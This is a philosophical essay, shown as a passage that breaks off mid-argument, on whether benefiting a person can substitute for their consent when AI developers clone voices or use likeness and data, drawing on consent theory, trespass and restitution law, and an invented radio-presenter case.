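# Can benefit to a person replace their consent when AI uses their likeness or data?

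## Consent, benefit and the ways AI systems use people

People ordinarily consent before others use their names, faces, voices and personal data, but artificial intelligence has made it easy to use these without consent. A developer can train a system on people's recordings, pictures and text, and the system can then imitate a particular person's voice or writing. Some people have sued. In October 2026, a California judge let the former radio host David Greene proceed with a lawsuit against Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, the company's research and note-taking tool (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). The ruling requires Google to answer Greene's claims but does not decide whether he is right. Two months earlier, Google and Meta were urging federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who allege that their voices were used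 to develop AI (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

People who use someone's likeness or data without asking sometimes defend it by saying that the person benefits, through publicity, money, better medical care or a lasting memorial. Whether such a benefit can replace consent depends on what consent is for.

### What consent does

Consent here means a person's power to make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) gives the example of cutting someone's hair, which is wrong when done to a stranger but permissible for a hairdresser whose customer has agreed to it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains why people have this power by its role in an autonomous life. Someone whose agreement made no difference to what others may do with her body or belongings would not be running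 those parts of her life. He distinguishes having the final say over a matter (sovereignty) from living in keeping with one's deep commitments (nonalienation), and an act can fit a person's commitments while taking the final say away from her.

The encyclopedia entry *The Scope of Consent* contrasts this personal power with the "building consent" that an official gives for a new house. The official has to check the plans against criteria, whereas a woman deciding whether a friend may borrow her camera has no criteria to meet and may agree for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim. This casts doubt on the argument from benefit, because proof that a use of her likeness or data would do her good gives her a reason to consent but does not replace her decision. If personal consent worked like planning permission, such proof might almost be enough to show that she ought to approve the use, and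 her missing signature would look like a formality.

Some acts, though, need little or no consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a requirement that becomes stronger when a medical intervention is riskier, weightier, more private or more controversial, and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest or less supervision. A busy nurse need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle. A defender of some AI use might therefore argue that it was too minor to need permission. This differs from arguing that a benefit replaced permission, but the two are easy to confuse because both rely on the idea that the person is no worse off. If the medical standard applies to AI at all, a company that profits from a copied voice is a poor candidate for leniency because it has a severe conflict of interest.

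### What makes consent valid

For consent to be valid, a person has to know what she is agreeing to, and she has to know more when the stakes are higher. Sun notes that a surgeon owes more explanation than a hairdresser. Courts have judged how much information is required by what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this particular person would want to know given her own values, however odd. The last standard is the hardest for a developer to meet. For example, a voice actor who would never lend her voice to gambling advertisements would have to be told if it might be used in them.

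She also needs the capacity to decide, which varies with the decision. According to *The Scope of Consent*, a person with dementia may be competent to let a neighbour into the house but not to decide on major surgery. Her choice must also be free. In Enoch's example, a person who hands a wallet to an armed robber does not give the robber a right to it. Bioethicists worry that benefit can itself undermine consent through "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that a person can no longer think properly about the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who have studied the idea believe this happens less often than practitioners fear.

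Consent also has a scope, which limits who may act on it and what they may do. A patient who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her leg. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) think that generative AI undermines this limit. They imagine a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system on the understanding that it will narrate audiobooks. The resulting model could also make that voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Since nobody can list in advance everything such a model might say, they conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

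That seems too strong. All consent involves some ignorance of detail, as *The Scope of Consent* points out: whoever lends a camera does not know what pictures the borrower will take. A person who gives tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for research, can permit projects that nobody has thought of yet without permitting the sale of her data or its use by the police. (Medical ethics often requires more specific information than this, but that is a duty in addition to consent.) Likewise, the voice actor can agree to audiobooks without knowing the titles, and that agreement does not cover the political endorsement. The example does show, however, that once a working copy of the voice exists, little prevents whoever holds it from using it in ways the actor did not permit.

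The last issue is whether people can withdraw consent. Sun argues that they must always be able to withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies, even if they earlier asked others to ignore any change of mind. She does not extend this to property, since someone who gives a present cannot demand it back. A recorded voice is hard to place in either category because it comes from a body but can be transferred as a file. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people may withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. However, Pistilli and Trevelin write that removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model may require retraining the whole model, and even that may leave traces.

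### Kinds of consent

Actual consent is permission that a person has really given. They may give it in words, as when a customer tells a hairdresser to take off two inches. Implied consent, which philosophers also call tacit, is actual consent given by conduct, as when a patient sees the needle and silently holds out an arm. The gesture signals consent because nurse and patient share a convention about what it means. Without such a convention, silence signals nothing. Philosophers still dispute whether consent needs an outward sign, and Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists as an open question whether a mental attitude might be enough. That possibility is little help to a developer because, as Sun observes, even if private willingness could make an act permissible, a person who acts without good reason to believe in it may still deserve blame.

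Presumed consent treats a person who has said nothing as willing, on the assumption that she probably is. A school relies on it when it prints class photographs in its newsletter unless a parent objects. This is an opt-out rule, which counts silence as consent. Under an opt-in rule, the school would need the parent's agreement first. Some bioethicists call presumed consent a fiction, because failing to object is not agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the term is more defensible if it means that the person presumably would have agreed had she been able to decide.

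On that reading, it comes close to hypothetical consent, the permission a person would have given under stated conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes someone about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A bystander who cannot explain in time holds her back. She has not agreed to this and is trying to get across, but she would have agreed had she known the danger. Whether the same woman would have consented can depend on whether the condition is "if she were awake", "if she were informed" or "if she were rational", so anyone who wants a particular answer can look for the condition that yields it.

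Predicted consent is a model's estimate of whether a person would agree to something, based on data about them. For example, a photo app might learn which pictures a user sends to her family and predict that she would be happy to share today's picture. The idea is most developed in medicine. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes how it would adapt a language model to the individual patient's own data, whereas an earlier design inferred a patient's wishes from population data. Such predictions can be wrong about what a person would say, and it is a separate question whether what they would say can replace their actual consent.

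Subsequent consent is approval given after the act. Dougherty (2014) imagines that Bethany offers an acquaintance a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws the offer because she wrongly suspects him of stealing her garden gnome. He has proof of who stole it, so he knows she will later tell him that crossing would have been fine, but it would still be wrong for him to cross today.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, disagrees with the usual view of such approval. He holds that all consent is at its core an attitude of not minding, in which a person gives up any claim to compensation, and that people can take up this attitude after an act as well as before it. Sun replies with the case of a patient who refuses cosmetic work during an operation on his broken nose. The surgeon does the work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged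 him, and it is hard to disagree, given that he had said no. But even if Chwang is right, his view gives less support than one might expect to the claim that benefit can replace consent, because he denies that being glad about an act is the same as consenting to it. If a prankster throws a man's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the man can be glad that it happened and still claim compensation for his soaked belongings.

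### Whose benefit, and whether it occurs

Benefit to the person means a gain to the one whose data or likeness (her name, face or voice) someone uses. Gains to a product's users, its developer or the public support a different kind of argument. A defender of opt-out organ donation can point to the patients who receive organs and never mention consent, which amounts to claiming that the good to others outweighs the donor's right to decide. An argument from the person's own gain has to show that she has no grounds for complaint even though nobody asked her. An app that reads aloud to blind people might help its listeners, earn its maker a profit and make a forgotten voice famous, but the help to the listeners does not show that the voice's owner gained anything.

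When a company decides whether to use someone, it can only forecast the benefit to that person, and the benefit may also fail to occur. Exposure, the publicity that supposedly repays a person for the use of her name, voice or face, is especially easy to claim, yet a million people can hear a voice without any of them learning whose it is. People misjudge benefits even after a full consent procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants in clinical trials tend to overestimate what they will gain and play down the risks, partly because they do not grasp that a trial aims at knowledge and not necessarily at their own good. Any benefit must also be weighed against losses. A narrator who receives a fee for a cloned voice and then loses her bookings to the clone may have gained nothing overall.

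### Learning, predicting, imitating

An AI developer can learn from a person's data, predict something about the person, or depict and imitate them. Permission for one of these uses does not cover the others.

Learning happens in training, when a developer adjusts a model by running large amounts of data through it. The book narrators allege this kind of use. The finished product need not sound like any of them, and one narrator's share in it may be too small to trace, so any benefit a company claims for training is more likely to go to the public than to that narrator.

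As an example of prediction, Pistilli and Trevelin describe how the American retailer Target built an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products, so that it could advertise baby goods to them. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving these advertisements, and later discovered that she was pregnant. Target could say that the offers were useful to such customers. But the daughter had disclosed only some purchases, and the algorithm inferred from them a fact about her health that few people would expect their shopping to reveal.

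Imitation is the most visible of these uses. It includes digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance, and digital duplicates, which are AI systems that imitate a particular person and can act or answer without that person's direct control. The right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's identity, applies mostly to imitation. A developer could put a single recorded interview to all of these uses by training a general speech model on it, estimating the speaker's age or health from it, and cloning the speaker's voice.

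### The radio presenter

The following case is invented. A company makes an app that reads articles aloud. It uses old broadcasts to clone the voice of a retired radio presenter and offers the voice to subscribers. She is in good health and the company could have reached her by letter, but it doesn't contact her. Listeners recognise the voice, newspapers run pieces about her career, and she regains a reputation that had faded. The company then sends her $20,000.

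These facts favour the company, because the benefit is real, goes to her, and is partly cash. But she never actually consented, and her silence before the launch did not imply consent, since she did not know there was anything to object to. If asked, she might have agreed gladly, or she might have refused because she was tired of hearing her own voice when she retired, or because she despises half the publications the app reads out. If she banks the cheque, the company may take that as later approval, but people also accept money as partial compensation for a wrong.

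Asking whether the benefit "makes it all right" can mean several things. One is whether the benefit makes the use permissible. If it does, the company did nothing wrong and the $20,000 was a courtesy. But people are free to give or refuse consent as they choose, and this counts heavily against that conclusion, at least when the use is serious enough to need consent and the person could have been asked.

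The question may also be whether the benefit only reduces the wrong, or only reduces the remedy. A wrong can be serious even when the remedy is small. The patient with the new nose has suffered a serious wrong but may have little damage to show for it. Similarly, the payment might reduce what the company owes the presenter without addressing her complaint that nobody asked her.

The remaining possibility is that the benefit is only evidence of what she would have agreed to. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent might be evidence that an act is permissible, even if it never makes the act permissible. The presenter's gain would then be evidence of her hypothetical consent. The strength of that evidence depends on the presenter. An offer of $20,000 is good evidence that she would have agreed if she used to record advertisements for half that, but very weak evidence if she turned down every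 commercial offer of her career. The revival of her reputation came only after the launch, so the company could not have used it as evidence when deciding whether to write to her.

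## Whether an unrequested benefit can wrong the person who receives it

Some benefits need no permission. An admirer who pushes an envelope of cash through a stranger's letterbox does not wrong her, although she never asked for the money, because he has used nothing of hers. It is harder to judge a benefit that comes attached to a use of the person, as when the company in the invented case clones the retired presenter's voice and then sends her a cheque. The company's defence, the argument from benefit, runs as follows:

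1. An act wrongs a person only if it leaves her worse off.
2. This use of her voice leaves her no worse off.
3. Therefore this use does not wrong her.

Anyone who thinks the company wronged her has to reject at least one of the premises. Philosophers have mostly used cases of trespass to test the idea that an act wrongs someone only if it causes them a loss.

### Wrongs without a loss

Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, imagines letting himself into someone's home while she is out and taking a nap in her bed. He opens the lock without damaging it, lays his own sheets over hers, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace. She has lost nothing, yet most people think he has wronged her. He explains that the home is hers, so she decides what it is for, and he used it for a purpose of his own. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "the individual is sovereign" over his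 body and mind. Ripstein argues that anyone who accepts this must give up Mill's own harm principle, which allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

Courts have long treated trespass to land in this way. The casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints an 1835 North Carolina decision about a man who entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that he had not trespassed. The higher court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the extent of the injury affects only the damages.

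Unlike occupying a field, however, using a voice does not shut anyone else out. Courts have also protected owners less when an intrusion is intangible. *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes two cases in which owners tried to stop people from projecting images onto their buildings. The owners lost because light is intangible and the projections had done the buildings no economic harm. Anyone extending the trespass argument to voices therefore has to explain why copying a voice is more like occupying someone's bed than projecting light onto their building.

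Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, explains the wrong by comparing it to forgery. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before A can write the cheque, B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. A has paid only what he owed, but B has still wronged him, because the decision to authorise the payment was A's. In Kirkpatrick's view, people have a similar authority over what others make their faces and voices appear to do. A developer who generates new speech in someone's voice makes that person appear to say things they never chose to say. Labelling the speech as artificial does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. If anything, the company has a weaker defence than B, because B was owed the £50 and the presenter owed the company nothing.

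Not everyone shares these intuitions. Kirkpatrick's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Carl Öhman, is a pornographic deepfake that its maker keeps to himself, using technology that guarantees nobody else can ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick thinks this is wrong but admits to a stalemate with readers who disagree. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers whom he discusses, do not find it obvious that such a maker does anything inherently wrong. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) also attributes most of the harm to distributing generated likenesses and little to making them. The disagreement matters much more for private copies than for a voice that a company offers to subscribers.

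Opposition to paternalism, which is interference with a person for her own good, is another reason to doubt that people are wronged only when they lose something. Suppose a man secretly cancels his sister's order for a sailing boat that would have used up her savings, and the next year she badly needs the money. She is better off, but it was her money, and she can reasonably resent what he did. The better objection to his paternalism is that the decision belonged to her, even if she was going to make it badly. Another objection, that people usually know their own good better than others do, doesn't help here because the brother happened to be right. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, gives the example of someone in their early twenties getting a giant squid tattooed across their whole face. This is unwise, but the person's say-so still settles what others may do to that face.

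A refusal is binding even when it is foolish. If the presenter would have turned down $20,000 out of spite towards a former employer, the company would still have had to leave her voice alone. The company wanted a popular app and had no particular interest in her retirement, so it was not acting paternalistically. But when it defends itself afterwards by saying that she gained, it uses a paternalist's justification without having acted out of concern for her.

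### How harm-based theorists reply

Theorists who give harm a central place in morality or law can agree that the sleeper wrongs the owner of the bed, as Edwards does in *Harm Principles*. The dispute is over whether harm can explain why the act is wrong, or at least justify a rule against it.

One reply is that the sleeper does set back the owner's interest in controlling her home. Joel Feinberg, a leading defender of a harm principle, held that a trespass can affect one of the owner's interests even if she never notices it and her prospects in life stay the same. If that is right, the company cannot easily say that the presenter lost nothing, because it took away her decision about her voice. It might answer that she lost a little control but gained a lot in other ways, so she is better off overall.

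Whether this answer works depends on what kind of interest people have in control. If it is one interest among many, like comfort or income, enough money can outweigh it. Kirkpatrick, following the philosopher David Owens, treats it as an interest in having one's permission determine what others may do, one that matters for its own sake. It seems to follow that the person also gets to decide what price, if any, would be enough. A company that sets the price itself and pays it takes that decision away from her too.

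Another reply is that prohibiting all trespass would probably prevent harm, even though some trespasses do none. Edwards compares such a law with one that prohibits only harmful trespass. If harmless trespass were legal, more people would let themselves into houses they believed to be empty, and some would find the occupant at home. Householders would spend more on security, and those who couldn't afford to would enjoy their homes less.

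This is an argument about criminal law, but Edwards also explains how such a rule can make a harmless act morally wrong. An expert driver may be able to speed safely on a deserted road. Novices who think they are experts believe their driving is safe, so a rule against dangerous driving alone will not restrain them, but some will respect a speed limit. If the limit prevents enough harm and burdens safe drivers only a little, the expert also acts wrongly by breaking it.

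This reasoning applies fairly well to voices. If developers were free to clone anyone's voice without asking whenever they expected that person to benefit, some would misjudge the benefit and others would predict whatever suited them. Narrators would lose bookings to clones that were supposed to promote them, and people with recognisable voices might stop putting recordings online. A rule against such cloning would be only a small burden on honest developers, who could ask anyone they were confident would benefit. Gardner defends property rights in a similar way. He argues that owners are often wasteful or petty, but that wide authority over one's own things may still be justified if the system as a whole leads to better use of them than the alternatives would.

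Ripstein and others object that arguments of this kind give the wrong reason. The woman whose bed the stranger slept in has a complaint of her own, separate from the cost of better locks for other householders. Edwards answers that his principle limits what the state may criminalise and is not meant to explain what makes an act wrong. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it leaves her complaint unexplained, and Ripstein's appeal to sovereignty seems to explain it better. However, Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, finds sovereignty especially unattractive as a basis for protecting people who lack the capacity to govern their own lives. He concludes that a valid principle for criminal law has to draw on both harm and sovereignty.

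Neither side of this dispute helps the company. Theorists who count lost control as a harm will say the presenter did lose something, and those who appeal to the general practice accept that an act can be wrong without leaving its victim worse off.

### Whether she is really no worse off

Even if only a loss could wrong someone, the company would still have to show that the presenter suffered none. It would probably add up the good and the bad and point to the total. Seana Shiffrin, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), describes a case in which the total seems to be the wrong thing to look at. A rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot communicate with them. He drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care to avoid people, but one breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the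 gold and admits that he is better off overall. Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint against the donor.

Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescue. Someone who breaks an unconscious man's arm while dragging him away from a worse injury has done nothing wrong, although the man did not consent. The rescuer inflicted a harm to prevent a greater one, whereas the donor inflicted a harm to confer what she calls a pure benefit, a good that does not consist in removing or preventing any harm. She holds that it is much harder to justify harming people without their consent for the sake of pure benefits, even very large ones. Anyone who rejects this distinction because they think only the total of benefits and harms matters also has to accept something few people would, that a stranger may break someone's arm as long as he leaves enough money beside her.

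Exposure, money and a flattering memorial are mostly pure benefits in this sense, because they can improve a life but don't usually rescue anyone from injury. Some medical uses of data do, and the argument for those is better. But Shiffrin's case depends on a harm, the islander's broken arm, so a cloned voice that does its owner no harm looks more like the nap than the falling gold. Her distinction matters when, for instance, a clone takes some of a narrator's bookings and the developer replies that the publicity was worth more than the lost fees.

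The law of restitution, which deals with when people must give back or pay for gains they have received, also raises the question of who decides what a benefit is worth. Spence, in *In Defence of Subjective Devaluation* (1998), describes a homeowner who returns from holiday to find that a paving company has paved the driveway by mistake. The house would now sell for more, but the owner liked the gravel and would rather spend the money on other things. Traditionally, the company cannot recover payment, because the owner may reply that the paving is worth nothing to her, whatever its market value. Lawyers call this reply subjective devaluation. An owner cannot use it if she freely accepted the service, meaning that she knew the provider expected payment, had a chance to refuse and took it anyway.

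In *Benedetti v Sawiris* (2013), three judges of the UK Supreme Court suggested that a court could reduce an award for services if the recipient valued them at less than the market price. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013), a court cannot normally increase an award because the recipient valued the services at more than the market price.

Some courts and scholars favour a rival doctrine of "incontrovertible benefit". Under its broadest version, the homeowner would have to pay because she could turn the improvement into money by selling the house. Spence objects that this would override the priorities of someone who has done nothing wrong. But he accepts that a court need not believe a recipient who denies a benefit when no reasonable person would, and that she can hardly deny that money benefits her, since she can spend it on whatever she values.

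These cases are about whether a recipient has to pay for a benefit, and nobody is asking the presenter to pay. But if a homeowner may say that smooth tarmac is worth nothing to her, a retired presenter may surely say the same of fame. Publicity that would delight an actor looking for work may be a nuisance to someone who retired to be left alone. The app company also has less excuse than the paving company, because it knew whose voice it was using, whereas the paving company made an honest mistake.

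A person can also benefit from something and still be worse off than she should have been. Spence discusses a man whose house caught fire and whose call for help brought a fire brigade from outside his district. The brigade put out the fire and later sued him for the cost. He had benefited, but he was entitled to the same service free from his own brigade. The court made him pay, and a standard treatise criticised the decision. Likewise, the presenter may have gained $20,000 compared with never being used, but lost $40,000 compared with a fee she could have negotiated.

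Some philosophers define harm partly by what a person is entitled to. Edwards quotes Joseph Raz, who counts a person as harmed if she is worse off than she was or than she is entitled to be. If the presenter is entitled to decide who clones her voice, the company harmed her under this definition, however much it paid. But we must know what she was entitled to before we can apply the definition, so the company cannot use the absence of harm to prove that it respected her rights.

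The party that profits from the use usually makes these comparisons. It is likely to count the newspaper profiles and forget the fee it avoided negotiating. Its figures may be correct, but they are a poor substitute for asking her whether she thinks she gained.

### Uninvited help in German law and the common law

The law addressed uninvited help long before voice cloning existed. Suppose a pipe bursts while a man is abroad, and the woman next door calls a plumber and pays the bill. German lawyers call this managing another's affairs without a mandate. Under section 677 of the German Civil Code (*Agency without specific authorisation*), she must act as his interests require in view of his real or presumed will. If she should have realised that he would not want her to step in, section 678 makes her liable for any resulting damage, even if she was otherwise careful.

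Under later sections of the code, she must tell him as soon as she can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for his decision. She can recover her expenses if stepping in served his interest and matched his real or presumed will. If it served only his interest, she can generally claim no more than the enrichment he has kept. There are a few exceptions, such as when she carries out a duty of his that the public interest requires someone to perform in time. Otherwise, these rules treat benefit as one condition among several. If someone knowingly treats another's affair as his own without any right to do so, the rules also allow the other person to claim his profits. A company that offers a stranger's voice to its subscribers looks more like that person than like the woman with the plumber.

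Common-law courts, such as those of England and Canada, have been more reluctant to reward help that nobody requested. In an English case of 1886 that Spence cites, Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". The helpful neighbour might therefore have no legal claim to repayment. Courts make exceptions for emergency rescue and salvage at sea. They also let an undertaker recover reasonable costs from a dead person's estate, typically when nobody could reach the person's representatives in time for the burial.

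Someone who wants to encourage good neighbours may well prefer the German approach. But neither approach helps the company, because German law requires the helper to ask when she safely can, and the common-law exceptions mostly cover people who had no time or nobody to ask. These rules govern who owes money to whom, so they cannot prove that the company acted immorally. They do show that a legal system can welcome uninvited help without letting the helper alone decide what is good for someone else.

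### The case for stepping in unasked

Defenders of beneficial intervention have strong examples too. Few people would blame the bystander at the unsafe bridge, and some uses of personal data look equally innocent. Suppose a bank receives a call from someone who sounds like an elderly customer and wants to transfer all her savings. The bank compares the call with old recordings of her, finds that the voice is cloned, and blocks the transfer. The customer had never agreed to the comparison. It would be odd for her to say that the bank had wronged her, and even odder to wish that it had asked for her consent first.

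Defenders can push this further. Control over one's life is valuable largely because it helps the life go well. When a use costs a person nothing she would notice and saves her from ruin, insisting on her authority can look like devotion to a rule for its own sake. Asking has costs as well, since some people are impossible to find and others never open the letter, and they then miss out on benefits they would have been glad to have. If the reason for giving people authority over what is theirs is that the system works well, there should be exceptions where exceptions would work better. Gardner himself suggests taking some decisions away from property owners altogether when the stakes are too high to risk even a few unwise ones. (He also thinks that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely.)

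Critics should grant much of this, because a theory that condemned the bank would be hard to believe. But the benefit to her is only part of what justifies the bank's action. The bank prevented a loss, had to act before it could safely reach her, and had no reason to think she would object. If it had instead used the same recordings to give its advertisements a trustworthy voice, and then paid her more than the fraudster was trying to steal, she would have gained more. Yet it seems obvious that the bank should have asked her first.

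If using a person's likeness or data without her consent wrongs her only slightly, a large benefit to her may sometimes outweigh that wrong. But anyone who defends the use this way concedes that she has a complaint, which the argument from benefit was supposed to rule out.

### Applying the argument to the radio presenter

The company can make a respectable case that the presenter is no worse off. She can't plausibly say that $20,000 is worth nothing to her, and since she had retired, the clone probably took no work from her. The revival of her reputation is harder to assess. She may enjoy it or may be tired of journalists calling, and her view should count for more than the company's. The biggest doubt is whether she could have negotiated better terms. A company that wanted a recognisable voice might have paid her more if she had been able to refuse, and she had no chance to name a price,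 exclude certain publications or set an end date.

Suppose she likes the attention, and $20,000 is more than she would have asked for. The company's defence still fails, because it assumes that only a loss can wrong her. The company used her voice for its own purposes when it could have written to ask whether she was willing. On Ripstein's reasoning, this was wrong because the voice was hers to lend. Edwards's reasoning about the speeding driver supports the same conclusion, given what would happen if every developer did this. The company cannot compare itself to a rescuer, because she was in no danger that a cloned voice could have saved her from. It could still try to show that she would have said yes.

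## Hypothetical consent and what it can justify

If the company argues that the presenter would have said yes, it is relying on her hypothetical consent. Many philosophers think such consent justifies nothing, because nobody gave it. Enoch partly defends it in a 2017 paper, arguing that actual consent matters for more than one reason and that hypothetical consent can replace it only where one of those reasons applies.

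### Consent that nobody gave

He opens with three cases. In the first, an unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion to survive. She can't give the consent doctors ordinarily need, but she surely would if she were awake, and this seems to make the transfusion permissible. The second case concerns the state. Most citizens never agreed to its authority, so some political philosophers argue that they would have agreed had they been rational. The third is the woman held back from the unsafe bridge.

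Each case relies on a different hypothetical condition, namely that the person is awake, rational or informed. The people's actual behavior also differs. The patient is silent, while the woman at the bridge is trying to cross and the citizen may be refusing outright.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to all such arguments. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes his remark that counterfactual consent is "no consent at all". Dworkin was attacking the idea that courts should decide cases to maximise wealth because people would have agreed to that policy. He had earlier said much the same about John Rawls's imaginary social contract. As Enoch explains the objection, consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it. For example, the fact that an owner would have lent her car does not give anyone permission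 to take it.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent does not itself justify anything. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, fears death and cares about people and projects she would leave behind. Those already look like good reasons for the doctor to give her blood, and it isn't clear what her hypothetical agreement adds. Estlund's *Normative Consent and Authority* quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought that the moral justification comes from "whatever it is about the thing that makes it worthy of consent".

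Enoch turns this complaint into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. He states it for anything that hypothetical consent might justify. Applied to the patient, it runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
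4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

The app company might say the presenter would have agreed because the money was good and she would have enjoyed being remembered. If the argument is sound, her hypothetical agreement adds no justification beyond the money and the fame, so the company is still only arguing that she benefited.

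The objections are harder to answer together than separately. The political philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished theories that value consent because it engages a person's will from theories that value it because it shows she has good reasons. On the first view, hypothetical consent seems worthless, since she never exercised her will. On the second, her reasons can provide the justification without it. A defender of hypothetical consent therefore has to show that it concerns this particular person's will even though she made no decision.

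### Why her particular reasons might not matter

Enoch accepts the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument and rejects the fifth. He compares the case with science, where chemistry explains things even though physics underlies it. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures would make it soluble. If a biological process needs only a soluble substance, then the substance's solubility explains the process better than the particular structure it happens to have.

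The patient might likewise have agreed because she feared death, loved her family, always obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in all of these cases, and impermissible if she would have refused, the doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, not why. Actual consent works this way too, since someone who lends a camera for a silly reason has still given permission to use it.

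The reply works better for some conditions than for others. Under "if she were awake" and "if she were informed", the patient or the walker still decides on whatever grounds she likes. That may not be true under "if he were rational", because asking what a rational citizen would accept is already asking what there is good reason to accept. If "rational" means only choosing effective means to one's own ends, though, the reply may still work. A company that says "any sensible person would have taken the $20,000" is using a condition like "if he were rational". It substitutes its own claim about what a sensible person would decide for the presenter's decision.

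This shows only that hypothetical consent isn't useless just because there are reasons behind it, not that it ever justifies anything. To answer Dworkin, Enoch proposes a test for when a hypothetical version of something will do. The thirsty man wanted water to drink, so hypothetical water is no help. But someone might define red things as those that look red, then notice that a white wall looks red at sunset. They may reasonably switch to how things would look in normal light, provided the change fits their reason for linking colour to appearance. Applying the test to consent means asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent meets the same concern.

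### The Christian Scientist and the patient afraid of needles

To find out why it matters, Enoch compares five patients who need blood. Two are awake and refuse, one because she is a Christian Scientist whose religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids transfusions, and the other because of a terror of needles. Two more are unconscious but would refuse if they could, one for the religious reason and the other out of fear. The fifth is the unconscious woman from the opening case, who would gladly accept.

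He thinks a doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious man who is afraid of needles, even though that man would have refused. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that transfusing the Christian Scientist, whether awake or unconscious, is more troubling than transfusing the patient in the same state who fears needles.

Several obvious explanations fail to distinguish the two unconscious refusers. Both would say no if they were awake, and we can suppose that neither the fear nor the faith would survive if they were rational. Later gratitude doesn't distinguish them either. A Christian Scientist whose religion forbids accepting blood, but does not regard having received it as bad, might be perfectly happy afterwards, and her case would still seem different. Thomson suggested that if it is wrong to transfuse the believer, this is because surviving that way would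 be bad for her. Enoch replies that she could admit that survival would be good for her and still hold that she must not accept blood. That seems right, and it means her objection does not depend on any loss of benefit.

His own explanation is that the refusals differ in depth. The man would probably like to be rid of his fear and may hope that his wish to live will overcome it. The believer endorses her refusal. She wants to keep her commitment and be guided by it, and it is part of how she understands herself. (The idea of desires about one's own desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.) Transfusing her is therefore an assault on her self in a way that transfusing him is not. Most of the problem with transfusing him goes away once he is unconscious, because the doctor no longer has to hold down a frightened man, but the believer's commitment remains even when she is unconscious.

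One could object that only deep commitments now matter, which makes hypothetical consent irrelevant again. Enoch answers with the case of an unconscious, weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. His hypothetical consent counts in favor of the transfusion despite his commitments against it. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do, but he thinks this patient differs both from the steadfast believer and from someone with no such faith. If so, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. He adds that he hardly minds which takes priority, since a defender of hypothetical consent gets most of what she wants either way.

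Simons is less willing to rank people's refusals. He sees some force in the moral difference between refusing blood out of faith and refusing it out of fear, but doubts that it is enough to make one transfusion wrong and the other permissible. He is surer that the law should ignore the difference if there is adequate proof that both patients wished to refuse blood under any circumstances. A doctor who knows that the frightened patient signed a form refusing blood should be liable for battery if he transfuses him. The form makes Simons's example easier than Enoch's, because signing it was an actual refusal, but Simons's caution about ranking refusals is still sound. Many people would refuse to have their voices cloned just because they hate how they sound on recordings, and some of them may even wish they were less self-conscious. A developer that called this refusal shallow and went ahead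 would be deciding which of a stranger's wishes are really hers. Enoch himself says that one may not want even the state to diagnose citizens' deep commitments.

### The salt

Consent matters for reasons beyond respect for deep commitments. Enoch describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, because it is his body and he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though no deep commitment of his is at stake and salting his soup would not change the story of his life.

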